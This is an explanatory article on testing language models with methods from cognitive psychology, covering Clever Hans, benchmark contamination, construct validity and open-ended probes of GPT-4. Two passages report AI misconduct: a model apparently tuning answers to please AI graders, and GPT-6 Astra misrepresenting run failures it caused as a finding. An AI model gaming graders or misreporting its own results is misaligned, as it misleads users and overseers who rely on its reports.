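# Testing how language models reason with the methods of cognitive psychology

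## Why psychologists' methods were brought to language models

Cognitive psychology is the experimental study of how people perceive, remember, reason and solve problems. Since about 2022 researchers have applied its methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They give a model the kind of task a psychologist would give a volunteer, change the task in controlled ways, and use the pattern of right and wrong answers to infer what the model is probably doing. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) proposed the name "machine psychology" for this practice in a paper of that title. Researchers use these methods because a test score alone doesn't show how a model reached its answers, and so doesn't show whether it would correctly answer another question of the same kind.

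### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Sartori and Orrù (2023), in *Language models and psychological sciences*, give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after which a model may assign "dog" a probability of 99%. To produce an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then usually train it further on human judgements of which answers are better.

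Picking a token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If the network gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the token's probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and at temperature 1 it gives the right one 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, a ratio of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio to 16 to 1, so the model gives the right answer about 94% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers the ratio to 2 to 1, or about 67%. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) used temperature 0 for most of their tests, to get one fixed response to each prompt, and temperature 1 when they wanted to know how likely the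 model was to choose each option.

A single answer from a sampled model is one draw from a distribution, so testing a model only once can mislead. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will still get it wrong in about one trial in five. The developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) argued in an April thread that outsiders could not exactly reproduce a chat model's output because they controlled neither its version nor its random seed, and that they should therefore treat such models as "non-human subjects".

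A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. It still works by predicting the next token, but each step it writes becomes part of the text it conditions on, so it can use earlier partial results in later steps. The trace also gives researchers more behaviour to study, although it may not faithfully report the computation behind the answer.

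Developers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark usually produces a single number, such as the percentage of correct answers. BIG-bench, a well-known example, contains more than 200 tests.

### Three abilities that nobody can observe directly

Psychologists use "reasoning" to mean drawing a conclusion that the given information supports but does not state. The conclusion may follow by logic, by analogy with another case, or from knowledge of cause and effect. "Problem solving" means getting from a starting situation to a goal without a ready routine, so whether a task is a problem depends on who is doing it. For example, 7 × 8 is a problem for a child who has just started learning multiplication, but not for most adults, who remember the answer. "Comprehension" of a text means building a representation of the situation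 it describes that is good enough to answer questions about things the text leaves out.

Sartori and Orrù give an example that requires both comprehension and reasoning. Someone puts a ball in a cup, carries the cup to the bedroom, turns it upside down, then takes the cup back to the kitchen. To say where the ball is, the model has to infer that it fell out when the cup was turned over. GPT-4 placed the ball in the bedroom, while Llama, a much smaller model, placed it on the kitchen floor. One would expect GPT-4's answer from a system that keeps track of the situation, but also from one that has encountered many similar puzzles, and a single item cannot distinguish between them.

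In people as in machines, researchers can observe an answer but not the process behind it. Hagendorff and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to choose a task on which a subject with ability X should show behaviour Y and a subject without it should show behaviour Z. Y might still have some other cause, so the experimenter needs a control condition, a version of the test designed to rule out one rival explanation. A subject that fails to show Y might also still have X, just as people who make mistakes in easy sums can still do arithmetic. Psychologists therefore distinguish performance, what a subject does on a test, from competence, the ability it has. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, note that researchers on child development have long argued over the same point, since the incidental difficulties of a task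 can hide what a child is able to do.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal weights and activations, and Hagendorff and colleagues regard it as complementary to behavioural testing. They argue for behavioural tests largely on practical grounds, because the tests work on models of any size and on commercial models whose internals companies keep private, and because behaviour is what users encounter.

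### Clever Hans

The standard warning against inferring ability from correct answers is the case of a horse called Clever Hans. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the daily exhibitions in a Berlin courtyard where Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, showed what he had taught the stallion over four years. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. Asked for the factors of 28, he tapped 2, 4, 7, 14 and 28. He also seemed to read German, tell the time, know the calendar, spell out the names of objects in pictures, and identify which note to remove from a dissonant chord. Ordinary fraud seemed unlikely, because von Osten charged nothing and strangers could get correct answers while he was away. Experienced educators put the horse at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

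In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, met to decide whether anyone was using tricks to get correct answers from the horse Hans. They each watched a different part of his owner von Osten's body, such as his eyes or right hand, and saw no signal. They signed a statement ruling out intentional signs, as well as unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this as a finding that Hans could think, but Stumpf protested that the group had not addressed that question.

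The group tried a few questions whose answers the questioner did not know. In one set of five, Hans mostly tapped the starting number instead of the sum, and the members still found the results surprising. Oskar Pfungst, Stumpf's co-worker, saw that he needed many such trials, mixed with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame failures on the horse being tired. He ran them this way over the autumn. He also fitted Hans with large blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear but not see him, then step into view and ask again.

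| Pfungst's test | Ordinary condition | Control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | questioner knows the answer: 98% right (42 trials) | questioner does not know: 8% right (49 trials) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | sum known: 29 right of 31 | sum not known: 3 right of 31 |
| Tapping a requested number, in blinders | questioner in view: 89% right (56 trials) | questioner out of view: 6% right (35 trials) |

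The two controls support each other. Von Osten excused Hans's failures when the questioner didn't know the answer by claiming that the horse sensed the ignorance, lost respect and played about. But in the blinder trials the questioner did know the answer, and Hans still failed when he could not see the questioner. The discomfort of the blinders can't explain these failures, because Hans wore them in the successful trials too. Pfungst set aside 11 further trials in which he could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, Hans was right in 72% of 39 such doubtful trials, and anyone who counted those as "unseen" would have concluded that he did not need to see his questioner.

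Pfungst then found the signal. When people asked a question, they bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, their heads jerked upwards and Hans stopped. People made both movements without knowing it. Pfungst learned to make them deliberately and could then get any of the horse's responses without asking a question. In the laboratory he played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people each thought of a number. All but two made the same kind of movement, which was rarely as large as a millimetre.

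So it was possible to score over 90% on arithmetic without doing any, and honest, attentive observers had missed the reason. A language model has no questioner's face to watch, but the wording of a test question or an answer memorized from its training text can lead it to the correct answer without reasoning, as the questioner's head jerk did.

### From horses and infants to GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022) proposed treating GPT-3 "as a participant in a psychological experiment" in a study first posted that June, five months before the release of ChatGPT. They gave two reasons. First, language models were already beating people on most standard benchmarks, so scores were becoming less informative. Second, psychologists had designed their experiments to distinguish between different ways of solving the same task, which accuracy alone cannot do. GPT-3, which later models have far surpassed, gave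 respectable answers to famous problems but sometimes failed in odd ways when the wording changed slightly.

In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a commentary on Binz and Schulz's work, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) supported the programme but said it had far to go. They observed that systems that matched people on a benchmark had rarely matched them more broadly, because many popular benchmarks contain accidental regularities that let a system be right for the wrong reasons. They would have liked Binz and Schulz to explain why GPT-3 succeeded and failed where it did, but found the omission understandable, since behavioural scientists have run such experiments on people for over a century and are still far from finished. They doubted that GPT-3 reasoned about these problems as some people do, by trying out possibilities in working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates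 information. They noted that GPT-3 had no such store. Reasoning models have since weakened that contrast, because a written trace can hold intermediate results, though it need not work as human working memory does.

The comparison with infants came from Frank, who argued in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023) that methods from developmental psychology can help show what representations lie behind a model's behaviour. Developmental psychologists study minds that are unlike an adult's and cannot explain themselves, and they have learned to distrust their first interpretation of what infants do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, co-author of the commentary on GPT-3, returned to the subject in a 2025 keynote lecture. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines*, describes a dispute that began with a 2007 experiment. Infants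 watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it back down. The infants then reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that infants prefer those who behave kindly. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the character that pushed the climber down. The first author of the 2007 study replied in 2015 with experiments suggesting that the critics' scenes had obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that such exchanges, normal in psychology, are rare in the evaluation of AI.

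Unlike an infant, a language model may well have been trained on descriptions of the famous experiments, which limits the analogy. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues argue that understanding these systems must start from the problem they were trained to solve, predicting the next word of internet text. That is a reason to design the controls around a model's likely shortcuts instead of copying the ones that suited children or horses.

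### Two traditions, two kinds of answer

Evaluators have borrowed from two branches of psychology with different aims. Experimental psychologists change one condition at a time to find a mechanism. Pfungst worked this way, and he needed only one horse because his evidence came from comparing conditions.

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology behind intelligence tests, gives many items to many people to measure how much of an ability each person has. Items that the same people tend to get right presumably draw on something in common. Speed (2023) worked in this tradition when she gave GPT-3.5 standard cognitive and personality measures already validated on people. Testers in this tradition interpret a score *x* by how far it lies from the mean *μ* of a large reference group, in units of the group's standard deviation *σ*: *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. Sartori and Orrù explain that neuropsychologists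 usually call a performance impaired when it falls more than two standard deviations below the mean of healthy people. They complain that studies of language models seldom report the human average, and omit the spread when they do. They also cite data in which 80-year-olds averaged about 1.5 standard deviations below 50-year-olds on a wide range of tests, so the same raw score could count as impaired among 50-year-olds and ordinary among 80-year-olds.

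Hans shows what each tradition misses on its own. The educators who placed him at 13 or 14 years were making a rough psychometric judgement, and it was worthless because the items did not measure in a horse what they measure in a child. Pfungst's experiments exposed that, but experiments of his kind do not yield a scale on which to compare many subjects over many abilities. Ivanova (2023), in *Running cognitive evaluations*, puts the question that both have to face: if a model passes a human test for an ability, does it have the ability? An evaluation that uses both traditions to answer it goes through roughly these steps, though few studies take them all:

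1. Decide what to claim. Name the construct, the general ability at issue, and ask whether the test score reflects it.
2. Probe the model freely to find out what deserves a proper test, as Microsoft researchers did with GPT-4 in the 2023 "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" study.
3. Turn a human experiment into a form that a model can take, either a short written scenario or a task that a program runs choice by choice.
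4. Alter the questions so that the ability would still carry over and memory of the originals would not help.
5. Look past the final answer to the errors, the rules the model states and its reasoning trace.
6. Separate the ability from the incidental demands of the test, and give the same items to a described sample of people under the same conditions.
7. Combine tests into a battery that estimates each ability separately.
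8. Rate how much of each ability every item requires, so that results on one set of items can predict results on another.
9. Judge how much of the original claim the evidence supports.

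## What a benchmark score leaves out

The evidence an evaluation needs depends on the exact claim it is meant to support. Someone could cite a high score on GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, to show that a model solves school arithmetic problems written in English, that it reasons mathematically, or simply that it reasons. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark in detail and judged it generally valid for the school problems, but they were less confident that it measures logical reasoning in general. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also require arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three.

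### From a score to an ability

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test and someone concludes that it has ability A. The conclusion is safe only if all of these hold:

1. The model would get a similar score on other questions of the same kind, so luck played little part.
2. The model did not meet the questions, or close copies of them, during training.
3. The questions have no feature that gives away the answer to a system without A.
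4. The model worked out its answers instead of adapting stored solutions to similar problems.
5. The questions are a fair sample of the tasks that call for A.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which shrinks as the number of questions grows. For a score of 90% on 100 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%, and another model that scored 86% may be just as good.

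Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, is harder to correct for. Suppose a model has memorized a fraction *c* of the items and gets all of those right, while its accuracy on unfamiliar items is *a*. Its score is then *s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, which gives

*a* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

A score of 90% means an accuracy of 80% on unfamiliar items if the model has memorized half the test, but only 50% if it has memorized four fifths. Outsiders rarely know how much of the test a model has memorized.

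*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tries to estimate how much of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, language models have memorized. It tested whether six models could reconstruct a wrong option from the original question. Wrong options are fairly arbitrary, so a model that reproduces one exactly has probably seen the item. On average the procedure flagged 72.5% of the 513 questions, and the paper concludes that the models had memorized the vast majority. That seems too strong, because the method also counts partial matches, and a model that understands a question can often guess part of a plausible wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches (76.6%) but no exact recall on a companion measure. Better evidence comes from another experiment in the paper, in which most of the models lost accuracy when the questions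 were reworded.

*KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, gave a less worrying result. It showed three leading models the first 35% of each long question and asked for the rest, sometimes adding the name and year of the exam as a hint. It found no strong evidence that the scores came from memorized questions. But the models usually didn't try to continue the question faithfully, and a model that will not recite a question may still have stored its answer. This method can therefore miss real contamination, while the earlier one can raise false alarms.

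Contamination can also happen without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues point out that when many developers spend years trying to raise the same score, they keep the techniques that happen to suit that benchmark, which has an effect similar to training on it. Models also do much worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K than on the originals, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

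A shortcut is a feature of the test items that lets a test-taker get the right answer without the ability being tested, as the questioner's head movement did for Hans. A typical item in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. A program that always picked "not answerable" would get every item of this kind right without reading it. Test makers can prevent this by including passages that do answer the question.

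Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade free-form answers, so a model can also gain marks by writing what the grader tends to like. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, of doing this. He writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that the model seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

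A model can also solve a new question by retrieving a similar one that it has seen solved. For example, a question might be how long two pipes take to fill a tank together if one alone takes 3 hours and the other 6. Textbooks contain many such problems, which are solved by adding the rates and inverting the sum. Here, 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, so the answer is 2 hours. A model could match the wording to this template and fill in the numbers. It would then get the answer wrong if the second pipe drained the tank, because the rates must be subtracted and the answer is 6 hours. Schoolchildren use templates too, and a model that does so reliably can solve standard pipe problems. But a high score on them wouldn't show that the model can handle a situation for which it has no template.

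The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem with the deck-building video game Slay the Spire. The game is nearly ten years old, and models know a lot about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the group's researchers also had models play the sequel, which came out in 2026, to check whether the results depended on this knowledge. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95%, respectively. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so knowledge of the original may still have helped the model there, but the figures suggest that its results didn't come solely from that knowledge.

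Finally, the questions may cover only a convenient part of the ability. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Competitors are not allowed to use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could therefore score very well on AIME and still fail on problems of the same form with larger numbers.

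### Construct validity

All these failures concern construct validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the construct it is meant to measure and not something else. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality that they could not observe directly, so they looked at how scores on different tests correlate. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with scores on tests of different constructs.

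Suppose 50 models take four tests, one for each combination of subject (reasoning or knowledge) and format (multiple choice or written answers). The invented correlations below show what an evaluator might find in three cases.

| Pair of tests | Tests measure two separate abilities | Tests all measure one general ability | Tests mostly measure skill with the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and reasoning (written) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
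| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (multiple choice) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning (multiple choice) and knowledge (written) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An evaluator who compared only the two reasoning tests would get 0.80 in both of the first two cases and couldn't tell them apart. The evaluator would also have to compare the reasoning tests with a test of knowledge to see whether they measure anything besides knowledge. Varying the format matters too, since scores on two multiple-choice tests may agree just because some models are better at multiple choice.

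### What benchmark makers report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers attend to such things. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search. A small language model then screened out irrelevant articles, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5% of the articles.

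| What the article contains | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested, meaning that other researchers would define the same thing differently or that no clear definition exists. In 61.2% of cases, the ability being tested was also made up of several parts, which makes a single score hard to interpret unless the article reports the parts separately. 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, and another 27.0% took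 some of them from such datasets. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

These figures cover only what benchmark makers report, so they don't show how many of the benchmarks are invalid. A benchmark can measure the right thing even if its makers never argue that it does. The classification also involved a good deal of judgement. Two reviewers coded each article in a sample of 46, and their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Coding errors of that size would hardly change the finding that most benchmark makers don't report how uncertain their scores are. The review covers articles up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

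Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark makers. Its recommendations include stating what the definition of the target ability excludes, testing separately for skills such as following a format, holding back some items for later checks, and examining whether errors come from a lack of the target ability or from something else.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

A more direct test is to give many benchmarks to many models and look at the correlations. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 model families. Seventeen of the benchmarks were for capabilities such as reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization, and 39 were for safety. Desai and colleagues dropped eight, either because the models' scores were too close together or because the results depended heavily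 on formatting. For the rest, they ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated how well the rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two benchmarks put five models in the same order except that the top two swap places, *ρ* is 0.9.

Scores on reasoning benchmarks correlated well with one another, so the benchmarks passed the convergent test. But their scores often correlated just as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks. In terms of the invented table, the scores looked more like measures of one general ability than of two separate ones.

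The pattern held for individual questions. Desai and colleagues used a standard formula from psychometrics, in which the probability that model *i* answers item *j* correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ))),

with *θ*ᵢ for the model's ability and *b*ⱼ for the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks they fitted the formula twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted answers that they had held back. The measure was the probability that the formula rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, separate abilities should have helped most when one benchmark came from each group. They improved the measure by only 0.011 for those pairs, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.002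 for two knowledge benchmarks.

The method can tell abilities apart, as it did with refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it wrongly turns down harmless ones. Treating the two as separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062 for those pairs, far more than for reasoning and knowledge.

The format of the answers also affected how closely benchmarks agreed. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated how much the agreement between two benchmarks rose when they shared a concept and when they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the researchers distinguished only between answers marked by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Model rankings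 by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. This makes sense, since a model might answer "John" to the gym question out of bias or because it failed to notice that the text doesn't give the answer.

Reasoning and knowledge scores can be correlated across language models without measuring the same thing. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models with better training may improve at everything together, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of such a general factor. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what lies behind a set of correlations, can help separate reasoning from knowledge, and so can experiments that change the questions given to a single model. Still,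 because of the correlation, one model beating another on a reasoning benchmark gives little reason by itself to think that the models differ in reasoning rather than in knowledge.

### Level on an index, apart at work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of it. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task.

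In an earlier round in October, six models each got one attempt at 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Graders marked the work against a list of requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that this doesn't mean 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met mainly the easy requirements and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

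In that round, GPT-6 Astra, which does very well on benchmarks, had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then mistakenly presented these failures as an important finding about the other models' abilities.

One reason two models can tie on an index and differ so much at work may be that a single number can hide opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject and found GPT-6 Astra ahead of the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Another possible reason is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to mark, and in October the models did worst where the task was open-ended. This fits Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra. He found that it could solve extremely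 hard problems but was poor at working out what the user had asked for.

The hand-graded test has validity problems of its own. It has only a handful of tasks, with a single attempt at each, so part of a 17-point gap may be luck. The work is also graded by the standard of one small organization. Hong and colleagues also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. That is sensible for a test meant to find what models still cannot do, but it makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work they can do.

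### What task scores do well

Benchmark scores are still useful. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can run a benchmark again and should get nearly the same result. When a score depends on matching a fixed answer, the marking is hard to dispute. Benchmarks also take little work to run. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips to collect their data, which is less than six days on a server with eight such chips, whereas hand-grading takes a skilled person's time for every answer.

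Benchmark results are not always repeatable. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an older benchmark collection. For three models that both groups had tested, the average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where small differences in the format of the answers counted as errors. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast suggests that a fixed marking rule gives repeatable results only when the rest of the set-up is also kept the same.

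Benchmark scores are most useful for tracking change, because they allow a newer model to be compared with an older one even when it is unclear exactly what the benchmark measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took almost twice as long per task.

Scores can also track usefulness if the tasks are close enough to real ones. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. The best system completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones. They expect progress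 on them to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that a model could do a whole job.

### Proofs that nobody could have memorized

The best reply to the suspicion that language models only repeat what they have seen comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved problems in 2026 that had been open for decades. An OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the force that holds atomic nuclei together. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the version written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In November 2026 AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra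 and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that this proof is also in Lean and was produced using Claude.

Contamination can't explain these results, because there was no solution to memorize. Shortcuts can't either, because the checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so guessing the conclusion isn't enough. The systems must have drawn on techniques and partial results in their training data, as mathematicians draw on the literature. But combining these into a proof that generations of specialists had failed to find is more than adapting the solution of a similar problem. If reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the given information supports but does not state, these systems reason, though perhaps not in the way people do.

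However, a single proof doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*N*, which exceeds 99% for 500 attempts. If its operators have a program that recognizes valid proofs, they can discard the failures and keep a proof that works. Someone who asks the same system for a research plan has no such program, gets one attempt, and may not notice if the plan is bad. Bean and colleagues cite an example of this gap between performance and competence, in which repeated trials showed that models could do certain tasks but were unlikely to.

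Whether success on one kind of task transfers to another is an equally open question. An unsolved conjecture is hard, but both the problem and the standard for a solution are stated exactly. Epoch's tasks were much easier for a trained person, but they required the model to decide what a good result would look like. We assume that a person who can prove a famous theorem can also plan a simple experiment and notice when it has gone wrong, because these abilities tend to go together in people. They may not go together in a language model, so an evaluator has to test each of them.

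## Open-ended probing in the Sparks of AGI study

A test can measure only the abilities that its makers thought to include, so researchers with a new kind of model may start by trying whatever comes to mind. The best-known study of this kind is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper that Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research posted in March 2023, after months of early access to GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do any mental task a person can. The team concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of such a system, according to Synced's *Microsoft Does a Deep Dive on GPT-4, Finds “Sparks of AGI”*. This claim is weaker than the title suggests, and The Decoder quotes a passage in which the researchers deny that GPT-4 comes close to doing everything a human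 can do, or that it has goals of its own.

### Why the team set benchmarks aside

Some researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in September 2022. A limited number of them then got access to it under a secrecy agreement. *Greetings, People Of Earth*, an episode of the radio programme This American Life, describes how a small group met every Friday to compare their findings.

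Bubeck explained the team's approach in the first episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). The team did not know what text OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so they could not rule out that the text included benchmark questions. BIG-bench contains a hidden code for checking whether a model was trained on it, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck inferred that GPT-4 had been trained on all of BIG-bench, though this shows only that some of its training text contained the code. He also found the existing benchmarks too easy to be informative.

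Many of the abilities that interested the team, such as writing, conversation and tool use, involve tasks without a single right answer. A benchmark might score a model's positive film review by its similarity to one written by a person. A low score wouldn't show whether the model's review was worse than the person's or better.

Tests made for people had a different drawback. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. But interviewers assume that a candidate will remember one day's work the next. GPT-4 had no memory of earlier sessions, so it might not be able to do the job even with a score high enough for a person to be hired.

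According to Synced's summary, the team turned instead to traditional psychological approaches that draw on human creativity and curiosity. They made up questions they thought were not on the internet, looked at the answers, and followed up on whatever seemed interesting. This approach is closer to psychology than to benchmark testing, but it resembles the early weeks of a psychologist's project more than a finished experiment.

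### Eggs, a unicorn and a cat

In one probe, the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a laptop, a bottle, a book, a nail and nine eggs so that they would not fall. The earlier ChatGPT had proposed balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in three rows of three, and put the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap. Bubeck thought this was exactly right. ChatGPT's failure shows that a fluent language model could easily get the question wrong, but one good answer doesn't reveal how GPT-4 arrived at it.

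The most famous probe went through these steps:

1. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. He was fairly sure that nobody had published a unicorn in it. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew an oval body, rectangular legs with small squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head and a yellow triangle for the horn.
2. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorized a drawing. The team therefore deleted the lines of code for the horn and turned the animal to face the other way.
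3. They gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, explained that it drew a unicorn, and asked for the missing horn. GPT-4 put it on the head.

Eisenstein reports in *A test of artificial intelligence* that Bubeck inferred from this that GPT-4 had to identify which shape was the head, work out where the horn should go and at what angle, and change the code to match. Bubeck called it "undeniable evidence that reasoning is happening in those systems".

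The altered drawing was a real control, because a new session had no earlier conversation to copy from and a memorized drawing would not have fitted the changed code. But a unicorn's head is at the top whichever way it faces, so a model that put the horn on the highest large shape would also have passed, without identifying the head.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, tried a puzzle about beliefs. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. GPT-4 had to say where everyone would think the cat was when both men came back. It answered that John would think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. Psychologists give puzzles like this to young children. This one was already well known,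 so GPT-4's training data may have included it or something very similar, which makes the answer weaker evidence than the one about the eggs. Lee was delighted and disturbed by the answer, but told This American Life that he was not willing to say GPT-4 truly understood.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

The team also recorded failures. In Bubeck's favourite failure, GPT-4 had to change one digit in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, so that the total became some other number. If the target is 561, the total has to fall by 27, so the answer is to turn 21 into 20. Anyone who doesn't see this can still try the digits in turn. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and wrote that changing it would work. When it didn't, GPT-4 made further mistakes in justifying the choice.

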